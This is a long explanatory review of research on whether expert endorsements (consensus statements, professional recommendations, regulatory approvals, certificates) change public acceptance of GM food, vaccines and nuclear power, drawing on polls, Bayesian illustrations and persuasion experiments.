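# Does Expert Endorsement Shift Public Acceptance of Contested Technologies?

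## What counts as endorsement and what counts as acceptance

Expert endorsement is a public statement, by people or bodies with recognised expertise, that a technology is safe, beneficial or permissible. Scientific academies, medical associations and governments have issued such statements about vaccines, genetically modified (GM) food, nuclear power and water fluoridation. Part of the public distrusts each of these technologies. Public acceptance means whether people believe that a technology is safe, whether they support its use, and whether they use it or vote for it themselves. Researchers study the link between endorsement and acceptance because experts often support a technology much more strongly than the public does, and it is unclear whether telling people about expert support changes their minds.

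### The gap between scientists and the public

To measure the difference properly, pollsters have to put the same questions to both groups, which they seldom do. The best-known attempt dates from 2014, when Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, worked with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the world's largest general scientific society. Pew Research Center (2015), in *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues*, compared 2,002 American adults, whom interviewers reached by telephone, with 3,748 US-based AAAS members, who answered online. On three technologies the answers were:

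| View, 2014 | AAAS scientists | US public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating GM food is generally safe | 88% | 37% | 51 points |
| The US should build more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 86% | 68% | 18 points |

On some issues the public was less cautious than the scientists. In Pew Research Center's issue-by-issue account of the same surveys, 52% of the public but only 32% of the scientists favoured more offshore oil drilling, and the public was slightly more favourable to fracking. The three rows also measure different things. On GM food the pollsters asked about a fact, which a toxicologist plainly knows more about than a shopper. On nuclear plants and vaccines they asked what the country should do. A scientist's answer to that combines expertise with a view about cost, liberty and tolerable risk, which a lay person may reasonably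 weigh differently.

It also matters who counts as an expert. Anyone may join the AAAS, and most of its members have no special knowledge of reactors. Pew Research Center's *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue* gives the results by specialty: 79% of physicists and 75% of engineers wanted more nuclear plants, compared with 65% of all members. Biomedical scientists hardly differed from their colleagues on GM food (91% called it safe) or on compulsory vaccines (87%). A campaigner for nuclear power could therefore have accurately reported the support of either two thirds of scientists or nearly four fifths of physicists. Even the higher figure is well short of what most people understand by "consensus".

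Ignorance does not fully explain the gap. Acceptance of GM food rises with education, but only 49% of college graduates called it safe, 39 points below the scientists. In addition, 67% of the public thought that scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for people who explain risks to the public, cites Engdahl and Lidskog's warning that experts who control how an issue is defined tend to mistake disagreement with their definition for ignorance.

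The 2014 figures for the public are out of date. Public support for more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in spring 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*. That is six points below scientists' support in 2014, though scientists' views may have changed since. In a newer matched comparison, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. In Britain, Ipsos' *The application of science* grouped AI with the older technologies that polarise public opinion.

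### Five forms of endorsement

"Experts support it" can mean several things, and people who hear it may not know which.

A **consensus statement** reports that experts agree on a point of fact. In a typical example, *The state of the 'GMO' debate*, a study of media coverage, notes that major national and international expert bodies accept that food from GM crops is as safe as any other. Such a body vouches for the claim and for how widely experts agree on it, but does not thereby recommend growing, buying or subsidising the crops. A consensus message is the short version that campaigners or experimenters show to people, such as "90% of doctors trust the vaccine".

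A **professional recommendation** is advice to act. When the American Academy of Pediatrics tells doctors which vaccines to give at what age, it vouches that the benefits outweigh the harms for children of that age. Government agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) give the same kind of advice, but the two can disagree, and parents who want to follow expert advice must then choose which experts to follow. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, notes that an executive order from President Trump called for changes to the childhood recommendations, including splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three injections. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* describes a poll from months earlier, in March 2026, in which 35% of Americans had more confidence in the paediatricians' guidance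 than in the CDC's, and 8% had more in the CDC's.

A **regulator's approval** allows a company to sell a product for a stated use. The regulator vouches that the evidence met a legal standard, which for a vaccine covers safety and effectiveness. It does not advise any particular person to take the product, and it does not poll scientists. Even scientists can perceive disagreement among their peers about approved products. *How Scientists View Vaccine Hesitancy* asked scientists how much controversy there was among scientists over the value of vaccines that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. 27% answered "none at all", 51% said "not very much", and about a fifth saw at least some.

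An **ethics board's clearance** is a judgment that research is morally permissible. A board that clears a vaccine trial judges that the researchers will tell volunteers the truth, that the volunteers can refuse, and that the risk is proportionate to what researchers may learn. It usually decides before anybody knows whether the vaccine works, so its clearance is not evidence of effectiveness. Readers can easily mistake it for such evidence when a news story says only that a panel of experts "approved" the project.

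A **certificate** records an assessor's finding that a product or organisation meets a stated standard, and often takes the form of a label. The assessor vouches only for conformity with that standard, so a certificate is no more reliable than the standard and the inspection behind it. A "non-GMO" label, for example, concerns how a producer made the food, and a buyer who takes it as a finding about health is assuming something the assessor never examined. The same caution applies to certificates for AI systems, where more acceptance is not automatically better. The sensible goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how trustworthy a system is.

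### The ladder of outcomes

Acceptance has its own varieties, and they form a rough ladder:

1. Perceived consensus: a person's estimate of the share of experts who agree on a point.
2. Personal belief: what the person takes to be true, for instance that GM food is safe to eat.
3. Attitude: the person's overall verdict on the technology, favourable or unfavourable.
4. Policy support: the wish that government allow, fund or require it.
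5. Behaviour: taking the vaccine, buying the food, casting the vote.

According to the gateway belief model, a theory that much of the research tests, correcting people's perception of expert consensus changes their own beliefs, which then changes their worry and support for action. Each step can fail because it involves considerations that the experts' finding does not resolve.

People can know that scientists agree on a claim and still not believe it. In Pew's 2014 survey, 47% of the Americans who believed that humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time also said that scientists generally agree that humans evolved. These people would learn nothing new from a message about the extent of scientific agreement.

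Support for a policy can be much lower than belief in the claims behind it. In Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025), 84% of adults said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks, but 69% said healthy children should be required to have it to attend public school. Among Republicans, the figures were 78% and 52%. A likely reason is that people can fully accept scientists' findings without thinking those findings entitle scientists to decide policy. In the same survey, 62% of Republicans said medical scientists should have a major role in childhood vaccine policy, while 71% said parents of young children should.

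People can believe some claims about a technology more than others. In that survey, 63% of adults were highly confident that childhood vaccines are effective, while 51% were highly confident that the schedule (the number and timing of the injections) is safe. In October 2026, KFF found high confidence in many long-standing vaccines across both parties, but about half of parents mistakenly believed that spacing the vaccines out is healthier.

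Measured support for nuclear power depends heavily on what pollsters ask, so an advocate and an opponent could each cite an accurate figure as "public support". Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% of Americans favoured the use of nuclear energy in 2025. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on it, and that 45% would favour a plant in their own area while 53% would oppose one. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that, in the same month, 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the government to encourage nuclear production.

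People's behaviour doesn't always match their beliefs. In 2014, 57% of Americans called GM food unsafe, but only 35% of that group said they always checked for GM ingredients when shopping. A parent with doubts about a vaccine may still have a child vaccinated because the school requires it or because the doctor is ready to give the shot.

### Reading an effect size

Experiments on endorsement use many different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. An effect size is the difference between the average of the people who saw the endorsement and the average of those who did not, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter:

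$$d = \frac{\text{average with endorsement} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The variant *g* corrects for small samples and is interpreted the same way in practice. If people rate a vaccine's safety from 0 to 100 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.12 is a rise of 3 points and an effect of 0.55 is a rise of nearly 14.

An effect size can be converted into a share of people by assuming that people's inclination to accept a technology follows a bell curve and that a person accepts when their inclination passes a threshold. If half of an untreated group accepts, the threshold is at the average. An effect of *g* = 0.12 shifts the curve up by 0.12 standard deviations, which raises acceptance to about 55%. An effect of *g* = 0.55 raises it to about 71%. These are roughly the pooled effects of consensus messages on belief and on perceived consensus,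 respectively, so the two percentages illustrate how much easier it is to change what people think experts believe than what people believe themselves.

How much a given effect changes the share of people who accept a technology depends on how many accept it already. Where 37% accept, as with GM food in 2014, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations brings the share to about 42%. Where 90% accept, it adds only two points, because few people are left near the threshold. By the same arithmetic, the 2014 gaps between scientists and the public were about 1.5 standard deviations for GM food, 0.6 for vaccines and 0.5 for nuclear power. A single message with an effect of 0.12 would close about a twelfth of the gap on GM food and nearly a quarter on nuclear power. These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because the calculation assumes bell curves of equal width for scientists and the public.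 We also cannot tell from an average whether many people moved slightly or a few moved a lot. A negative effect in an experiment means that people moved in the opposite direction to the one intended, which researchers call backfire. One suspected cause is reactance, the resistance people put up when a message seems to threaten their freedom to decide.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In a survey experiment, researchers choose at random who sees an endorsement and then compare answers, so any difference beyond chance must come from the endorsement. In *When experts matter*, Lyons, Mérola and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of a consensus message this way on 5,087 people in Spain, and none changed beliefs about vaccines. Other experimenters vary the source cue, the information about who is speaking. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary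 at random, which lets researchers measure the influence of each feature. Survey experiments are good for identifying causes but a poor match for real life, because participants are shown the message directly, usually answer within minutes, and give up nothing by saying yes.

Field trials also assign people at random, but they count what people do, such as turning up for an injection. They cost more, and a result from one country's clinics may not hold in another's. In a natural experiment, researchers use a real event, such as a withdrawn recommendation, to compare people it affected with people it did not. The stakes and scale are real, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Public votes record a choice with consequences, but voters have also heard from opponents, so it is hard to isolate the endorsement's effect.

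Repeated polls cover whole populations over decades, but they are the weakest guide to cause. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of Americans who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% to 50% between spring 2025 and spring 2026, while the share who called childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% to 57%. Belief in vaccines may never have depended much on the CDC's advice, or it may follow trust down after a delay. For many people the order may be the reverse, and they stopped trusting the agency because they thought its new leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on its advice, as 68% of the public did. The rise described in the title of Brenan's Gallup report, *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (November 2026), is slight evidence against a delayed fall,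 although Gallup asked about importance and the Harvard pollsters asked about safety.

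## Why an endorsement might change minds, and why it might not

Experts' approval of a technology is informative only because they could have withheld it. How informative it is depends on how often they approve dangerous technologies, and on how often the listener thinks they do.

### Endorsement as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance that a technology is safe, and believes that a review board approves 95% of safe technologies and 30% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 400 are safe and 600 are not. The board approves 380 of the safe ones and 180 of the unsafe ones, so the chance that an approved technology is safe is

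$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.40}{0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.38}{0.56} \approx 68\%$$

The board refuses the other 20 safe technologies and 420 unsafe ones, so a refusal cuts the person's belief that a technology is safe to 20 in 440, or about 4.5%. The next table repeats the calculation for listeners who start with the same 40% belief but have different opinions of the board.

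| The board, as the listener sees it | Approves if safe | Approves if unsafe | Belief after approval | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 95% | 30% | 68% | 4.5% |
| Rubber stamp | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| In the industry's pocket | 50% | 80% | 29% | 63% |

One prediction is that a board's approval will not persuade anyone who knows the board approves nearly everything. Such an approval adds only a single point, because the board would almost certainly have approved an unsafe product too. The effect depends on what people believe about the board, so a lax board with a good reputation will still persuade people, and a strict board that people think is lax will persuade hardly anyone. The prediction is wrong if people give an approval the same weight after learning that the board approves nearly everything. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, a listener who thinks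 the board favours dangerous products should become more worried when it approves one, so backfire can be rational.

The other prediction is that withdrawing an endorsement moves opinion more than granting it did. With the selective board, approval adds 28 points and refusal removes 35. Before the verdict, the expected change in belief is zero, so the less likely verdict must move belief further. A body that approves most of what it assesses therefore shifts opinion more when it refuses. Withdrawal has a larger effect still because belief starts higher, at 68%. If the board reverses itself and the listener discards the old verdict, belief falls to 4.5%. If the listener treats the reversal as a second, independent verdict, belief falls to about 13%. Either way, the loss is about twice the original gain. This holds only if people take the withdrawal as evidence about safety. If they attribute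 it to a change of government, their belief should hardly move.

### Who is speaking

Most people don't know a board's error rates, so they have to guess them from what they know about the experts. Eiser and White, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, suggest that people who are uncertain look for an adviser who knows more than they do and is motivated to tell the truth. An adviser who lacks either quality would approve a larger share of the dangerous products.

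In the founding experiment on source credibility, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four disputed questions, including whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription and whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They attributed the same article to different sources for different students. They told some students that the submarine article was by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

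The main analysis used the 61 students who came to all three sessions. After subtracting the cases where opinion moved away from the article's conclusion, opinion moved towards it in 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. The students answered about as many factual questions correctly with either source, so the source's name affected whether they accepted the argument but had little effect on whether they understood it.

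Two details make the result less encouraging for endorsement campaigns. After four weeks the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had faded and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown. Hovland and Weiss attributed the growth to students remembering the argument but no longer connecting it with the source they had rejected. Every article in the experiment also had a named source, so the results could not show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation, whereas campaigners who recruit doctors or academies assume the first.

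The effect also varied by topic. It was largest on submarines (36.0% against zero) and modest on antihistamines, the question closest to a modern dispute over a medical product (22.6% against 13.3%, a difference of about three students). On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. The students' prior opinions mattered too. They found the conclusion justified about as often when a trusted source contradicted their opinion (50.0%) as when a distrusted source agreed with it (51.2%).

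If endorsements work through credibility, the same text should persuade more people with a recognised expert's name on it than with no name. Finding no such difference in a well-run experiment would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### How many experts agree

People can also judge a claim by how many experts agree with it. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz advised the Bush White House to stress that the scientific debate on global warming was still open, because the public would change its views if it came to think the science was settled. *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)* (Van der Linden, 2021) uses the same idea in a two-step model, in which perceived consensus affects belief and worry, and these affect support for public action. A consensus message contains no policy argument, so its effect should shrink at each step.

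Van der Linden bases the first step on two mental shortcuts: people assume that experts' statements can be trusted, and that agreement implies correctness. Bayes' rule partly justifies the second shortcut. If one selective board of the kind described above approves a technology, belief rises from 40% to 68%, and independent approval by a second board raises it to 87%. If the second board copies the first, belief stays at 68%. "97% of scientists agree" is therefore much stronger evidence for someone who thinks scientists reach their conclusions separately than for someone who thinks they follow their funders or each other.

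Van der Linden argues that campaigners who want to change beliefs can start with perceived consensus, because correcting a mistake about what other people think is easier than changing a deep-rooted worldview. A conservative can accept that most climate scientists agree without feeling that anyone has attacked conservatism.

The weak point is the link between perceived consensus and belief. Experimenters randomly assign who sees the message, but they don't control whose estimate of consensus rises. If the people whose estimates rise most also change their beliefs most, the first change may have caused the second, or both may reflect how open those people were to persuasion that day. Van der Linden proposes causal chain experiments, in which researchers manipulate each link separately, and notes that few people have tested the theory in reverse by lowering perceived consensus. A large rise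 in perceived consensus with no change in belief would count against the theory. Results so far are mixed. In a replication with about 6,000 Americans, the message raised perceived consensus by 0.88 standard deviations and support for action by 0.09. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that perceived consensus correlated strongly with support for vaccination, but found no evidence that it caused that support.

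### Whose side the experts are on

People who can't judge an expert's competence may still have a view about whether the expert shares their goals. Timothy Earle, Michael Siegrist and other risk researchers have built an account of trust on this idea, usually called value similarity. The account concerns social trust, which Siegrist and two co-authors, cited by the archives research project InterPARES Trust, define as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and other matters of public health and safety. On this account, a mother who thinks a health agency cares about children as she does will accept its advice on a vaccine she knows nothing about. If she thinks the agency cares mainly about industry profits, its scientific credentials will do little to reassure her.

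Slovic (1993) argues in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that conflicts over risk arise from distrust, which an open democracy tends to generate, rather than from public ignorance or irrationality. If he is right, a campaign that only supplies more information does not address the cause of these conflicts.

An endorser can lose trust by revealing values that part of the audience rejects. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 US presidential election. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment in which telling people about the endorsement reduced trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters and did little or nothing to raise it among Biden's. But when participants then read a statement about the consensus on climate change under *Nature*'s name, reminding them of the endorsement made no significant difference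 to whether they believed it.

Researchers still dispute how much trust matters. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that its importance varies with the hazard and the people asked, and that most of the evidence comes from surveys, which reveal little about cause. People may simply trust whoever approves of what they already like. In one of the surveys in *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology*, social trust had only a modest direct effect on acceptance, and worked partly by changing how beneficial and how risky the technology seemed. The value account would fail if researchers kept an expert's qualifications constant, varied the expert's apparent values, and found that audiences responded the same way.

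### Whether people recognise the experts as experts

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, proposed a more pessimistic theory. In their view, people form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values, and they decide who counts as an expert the same way. Two people can then both respect science and still disagree about what scientists think.

To test this, the researchers scored about 1,500 American adults on two scales of values, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They asked participants to imagine that a friend planned to read a book about climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns, and to judge whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Every author had a doctorate from a leading university, a post at another, and membership in the National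 Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an excerpt in which the author called the risk high, and others read one in which he called it low.

The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, sums up the theory as "culture is prior to fact". Participants with hierarchical and individualist values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept the author as an expert when he called the risk of climate change high. When he called it low, the egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely to accept him. The groups also disagreed about what most scientists believed about both climate change and nuclear waste.

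Even without loyalty to a group, an ordinary reasoner with a strong opinion will trust an expert less after he disagrees. Suppose a person is 90% sure that some risk is small. Before reading, they think there is a 70% chance that an author with such credentials is reliable, meaning right nine times in ten, and a 30% chance that he is no better than a coin toss. If the author calls the risk large, Bayes' rule lowers the person's confidence that he is reliable from 70% to 46%. If he calls it small, their confidence rises to 79%.

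The two explanations differ on what happens to the reader's own opinion. By the same calculation, someone who is 90% sure that the risk is small becomes only 72% sure after reading that it is large, even while thinking less of the author. On the strong form of the cultural theory, the opinion should stay the same or harden. The 2011 experiment can't separate the two explanations because it measured participants' verdicts on the author. If a consensus message moved people toward the consensus even when it conflicted with their values, that would count against the strong form, and van der Linden argues that experimenters have usually found this.

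### Being told what to think

Unlike these theories, reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, depends on how the endorser addresses the audience. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide the process into four stages. First, people believe they are free to do or think something. Second, somebody threatens that freedom. Third, they feel an urge to restore it, which usually includes anger. Fourth, they restore it, perhaps by doing the forbidden thing, encouraging others to do it, or disparaging whoever made the threat.

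Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, showed that the content of a message may have little to do with this. They told 99 women at Duke University that each would write essays on public issues, the first on federal aid to church-run schools, and that a student in another room would choose which side they would both take. The experimenters wrote the other student's notes and always assigned the woman the side she already favoured. One group got a polite note expressing a preference for that side, if that was all right with her. The other two groups got a curt note announcing a decision. One of these two groups expected no further orders, and the other expected one for each of five essays.

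The women then marked their real opinion on a 31-point scale. Those who had received the polite note moved 1.4 points further towards their original side. Those who expected only one order hardly moved, while those who expected five moved 4.2 points away from a position they had held an hour or less before. They had no objection to the view itself, so they must have been resisting the order.

The theory therefore implies that an endorsement's form matters. A consensus statement leaves the choice with the reader. A professional recommendation is closer to an instruction, particularly if it uses words like "must", and a mandate removes the choice. Commanding language provokes more reactance, with a correlation of 0.20 across the 33 studies pooled in *Message effects on psychological reactance*. But Sensenig and Brehm thought an expert speaker and a good argument would normally outweigh this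 effect, so reactance would weaken persuasion more often than reverse it.

Reactance theory is hard to refute because a failure to find backfire doesn't show that reactance was absent. The fair test compares commanding and permissive versions of the same endorsement. If the commanding version did just as well, reactance would matter little in practice. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* reports US experiments in which the stricter approach did better.

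### Objections that a finding of safety does not answer

People can believe everything the experts say about safety and still oppose a technology. A resident may accept that fluoridated water is harmless but object that nobody asked for her consent. A farmer may think GM maize is safe to eat but resent having to buy patented seed from one company every year. A town may trust the engineers who designed a nuclear waste store and still think it unfair to take the waste of distant cities. These objections concern consent, corporate control and fairness, and toxicologists or engineers have no special authority on those questions.

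A simple formula shows why a safety endorsement may leave such people where they were. Let *p* be the probability that a technology is safe, *B* its benefit if it is, *H* the harm if it isn't, and *C* the moral cost that a person sees in it either way. The person accepts the technology if

$$pB - (1-p)H - C > 0$$

If the benefit is 1 and the harm is 2, a person with no moral cost accepts once *p* passes 67%, so approval by the selective board, which raises belief from 40% to 68%, is just enough. With a moral cost of 0.5, the person needs to be 83% sure, and the same approval falls short. With a moral cost of 1 or more, even certainty about safety isn't enough. An endorsement of safety changes only *p*. Reducing *C* would require changing the technology's terms (by letting residents vote, for instance, or sharing the patent) or persuading the person that the moral complaint is mistaken. An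 ethics board might attempt to persuade them, but its clearance of a trial concerns the volunteers' consent, which doesn't address the complaint of a resident who never volunteered.

Perceived benefit deserves as much attention as moral cost because it had the largest influence on acceptance in the genetic engineering surveys. People who see no use for a product have little reason to accept it just because it is safe.

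People who trust the experts may also reject a technology for reasons that aren't moral. According to *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a study of GM food in China, Drottz-Sjöberg examined a referendum in Storuman, Sweden, on hosting a store for high-level nuclear waste, and found that people could trust the experts and still reject the proposal. Lennart Sjöberg's explanation was that people trusted the scientists but thought they did not yet know enough about possible harm. That would also fit a 2014 Pew survey in which two thirds of Americans said scientists lacked a clear understanding of the health effects of GM crops. An honest expert can answer this doubt only with more research or by saying what is not yet known. An assurance that 90% of colleagues agree may not address it.

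People may also state moral objections because these sound more respectable than fear. Someone who is uneasy about eating GM food may find it easier to criticise a seed company than to defend the unease. If so, a convincing safety endorsement should also soften complaints about companies. Researchers can check this by recording people's reasons before the endorsement. If those who cite consent or fairness change their views as much as those who cite safety, the moral objections contributed little to their opposition. Public votes are harder to interpret, since some people may also vote no because a noisy campaign has confused them.

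## Experiments that tell people scientists agree

Most experiments on expert endorsement use its simplest form, the consensus message. These experiments provide most of the evidence for and against the gateway belief model.

### The standard design

Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, used the design in a clear form. They recruited 696 psychology students in New Zealand and assigned them at random to five groups. Four groups read a consensus message, and the fifth, the control group, read none. The procedure had four steps:

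1. Students estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and what percentage of food scientists agree that GM food is safe to eat.
2. They read one sentence, which reported that either 97% or 63% of the relevant scientists agree on one of these points, and typed the percentage back to prove they had read it.
3. After a short science quiz, which put some distance between the message and the questions, they made the two estimates again, mixed in with four others.
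4. They rated their own agreement with statements about climate change and GM food on a scale from 1 to 7.

Other experimenters add questions about worry and support for government action.

| Message | Estimate before | Estimate after | Own belief afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% agree on climate change | 79% | 92% | 5.47 |
| 63% agree on climate change | 79% | 67% | 5.44 |
| None (climate questions) | 80% | 80% | 5.44 |
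| 97% agree on GM food | 57% | 87% | 4.37 |
| 63% agree on GM food | 64% | 64% | left out |
| None (GM food questions) | 57% | 58% | 4.02 |

The control group's estimates hardly changed, so the large shifts in the other groups came from the messages. On GM food the 97% message worked as the gateway belief model predicts. Estimates rose by 30 points, and belief ended 0.35 points above the control group's, or about 0.3 standard deviations. (The 63% message gave students a figure close to what they already thought, so Kerr and Wilson left that group out of the belief analysis.)

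The 97% message on climate change raised students' estimates of scientific agreement by 13 points but did not change their own belief. Most of them already accepted that humans are changing the climate, so their belief had little room to rise. It could have fallen much further, but the 63% message lowered estimates by 11 points without making students more doubtful, which went against the gateway belief model.

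The design has some weaknesses. The second estimate is partly a memory test, because the researchers ask for a percentage minutes after supplying one. In the 2015 experiment that introduced the gateway belief model, nearly a third of the people who read the message gave exactly 97% as their second estimate, as Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, found when he reanalysed the data. Some of them may have accepted the figure and others merely remembered it. At least the effect isn't just a response to any large number. Dixon (2016) showed some people an unrelated figure of 90, and it had no effect on their estimates of scientific agreement, according to van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*

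Another worry is that people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it a few minutes later. Czarnek and Kossowska tested this in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) by questioning about half of their Polish participants only after the message, and both groups responded to it in the same way. Rode and colleagues (2021) point to a problem that is harder to fix, which is that experiments show the message by itself to isolate its effect, while many people will otherwise meet it as a passing remark in a news story about something else.

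### The pooled effects

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. Reading a single consensus message raised perceived consensus by *g* = 0.55 and belief in the scientific fact by *g* = 0.12, about a fifth as much. The effects were very similar for climate change and GM food, but there were too few experiments on vaccines to draw a conclusion. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their answers to match, in which case 0.12 is a little too high.

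Most of this evidence on climate change came from the United States. To see whether it holds elsewhere, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran one experiment with 10,527 people on six continents. A control group read an unrelated message. A second group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Compared with the control group, the second group differed as follows:

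| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The effects shrink with distance from the message, as the gateway belief model predicts, and the last row shows no detectable effect. The researchers describe this as weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support. The result differs only slightly from that of the large American replication, which found an effect of 0.09 on support for action. That is just outside the interval here, and an effect of either size would be hard to notice in a poll. Većkalov and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which several kinds of message, including consensus messages,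 had no effect on support for public action.

These 27 samples don't represent their countries. The researchers recruited largely through social media, 68% of participants had a university degree, and the Lebanese sample had nine people. Participants already put the consensus at 85% on average, so the message could correct that estimate by only 12 points. People who started with lower estimates changed them more and also moved further towards believing that the climate is changing. Effects might therefore be larger in a less educated or more sceptical population.

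A third group read an updated message, which added that 88% of scientists agree climate change is a crisis. It did not raise worry, support or belief in a crisis more than the original message did. Participants had already guessed 84%, so they learned little. The researchers also suspect that 88% may be too low to persuade, because even a small amount of visible dissent can weaken a consensus message. That matters for the older technologies, since few experts can honestly claim 97% agreement on them.

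### GM food

People have more to learn about what scientists think of GM food than about what they think of climate change. The New Zealand students guessed that 57% of food scientists considered GM food safe, compared with about 80% for the corresponding question on climate.

In the earliest of these experiments, Dixon told participants that 90% of scientists believe GM food is safe to eat. This raised their estimates of scientific agreement but, as Kerr and Wilson report, had no overall effect on their own beliefs. A closer analysis suggested that the message did influence belief indirectly, by raising these estimates, mainly among people who already had a good opinion of GM food. The effect was weaker among people with a poor opinion of it, and was not significant in one of the two experiments. If this pattern is general, consensus messages on GM food are less effective with the skeptics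 campaigners most want to persuade.

Kerr and Wilson did find an overall effect, and suggested that their higher figure of 97% might explain the difference. They had chosen that figure to match the climate message, and doubted that it reflected real agreement on GM food. In the 2014 Pew survey, 88% of AAAS scientists called GM food safe, so an honest campaign would look more like Dixon's message than theirs. Their explanation also looks doubtful because Lyons and colleagues varied the degree of consensus in a larger Spanish experiment and found no consistent difference. The difference between Kerr and Wilson's result and the others may be due to chance. Their comparison included about 250 people, so their effect of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, a range that includes the pooled figure of 0.12.

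The Spanish experiment is the best evidence that these messages can work on GM food. Telling people about the scientific consensus raised their estimates of it, strengthened their own belief that GM organisms are safe, and reduced support for a ban. These effects were modest, but the drop in support for a ban is notable because support for policy is the outcome that changes least in climate research. People with a conspiratorial worldview were more likely to hold different beliefs about GM organisms, but the message was no less effective for them.

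Other results are mixed. Bode, Vraga and Tully (2021) studied how experts can correct misperceptions about GM food on social media, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that news of expert agreement can change attitudes. Another team tested consensus messages on GM organisms after the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of genetically engineered crops in 2016. They found no evidence that the messages change minds. They thought a better explanation for the results was motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's existing opinion.

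A consensus message may also fail because people don't know why agreement among scientists matters. Van Stekelenburg and three colleagues (2021) recruited about 1,500 Americans who thought either that GM food is worse for health than other food or that humans are not the main cause of climate change. They showed participants an infographic on the value of scientific consensus and how to recognise it, then a news article reporting a consensus that contradicted their belief. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding ‘Scientific Consensus’ May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs, but Not Climate Change*, the infographic and article together corrected beliefs about GM food better than the article alone, while the results on climate change were unclear. Van Stekelenburg suggested that Americans trust climate scientists less than biomedical scientists. If so, teaching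 people about consensus will help only where they already have some trust in the scientists.

### Vaccines

The most encouraging experiment on vaccines, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015), is also one of the smallest. It compared 163 Americans who read consensus messages with 43 who did not. Those who read the messages put the level of agreement among medical scientists at 90%, against 84% in the control group. They were also less inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism (2.15 against 3.07 on the researchers' scale) and more supportive of vaccination (6.21 against 5.66). With only 43 people in the control group, the difference in support is about twice its standard error, so the true effect on support could be anything from almost nothing to about one point.

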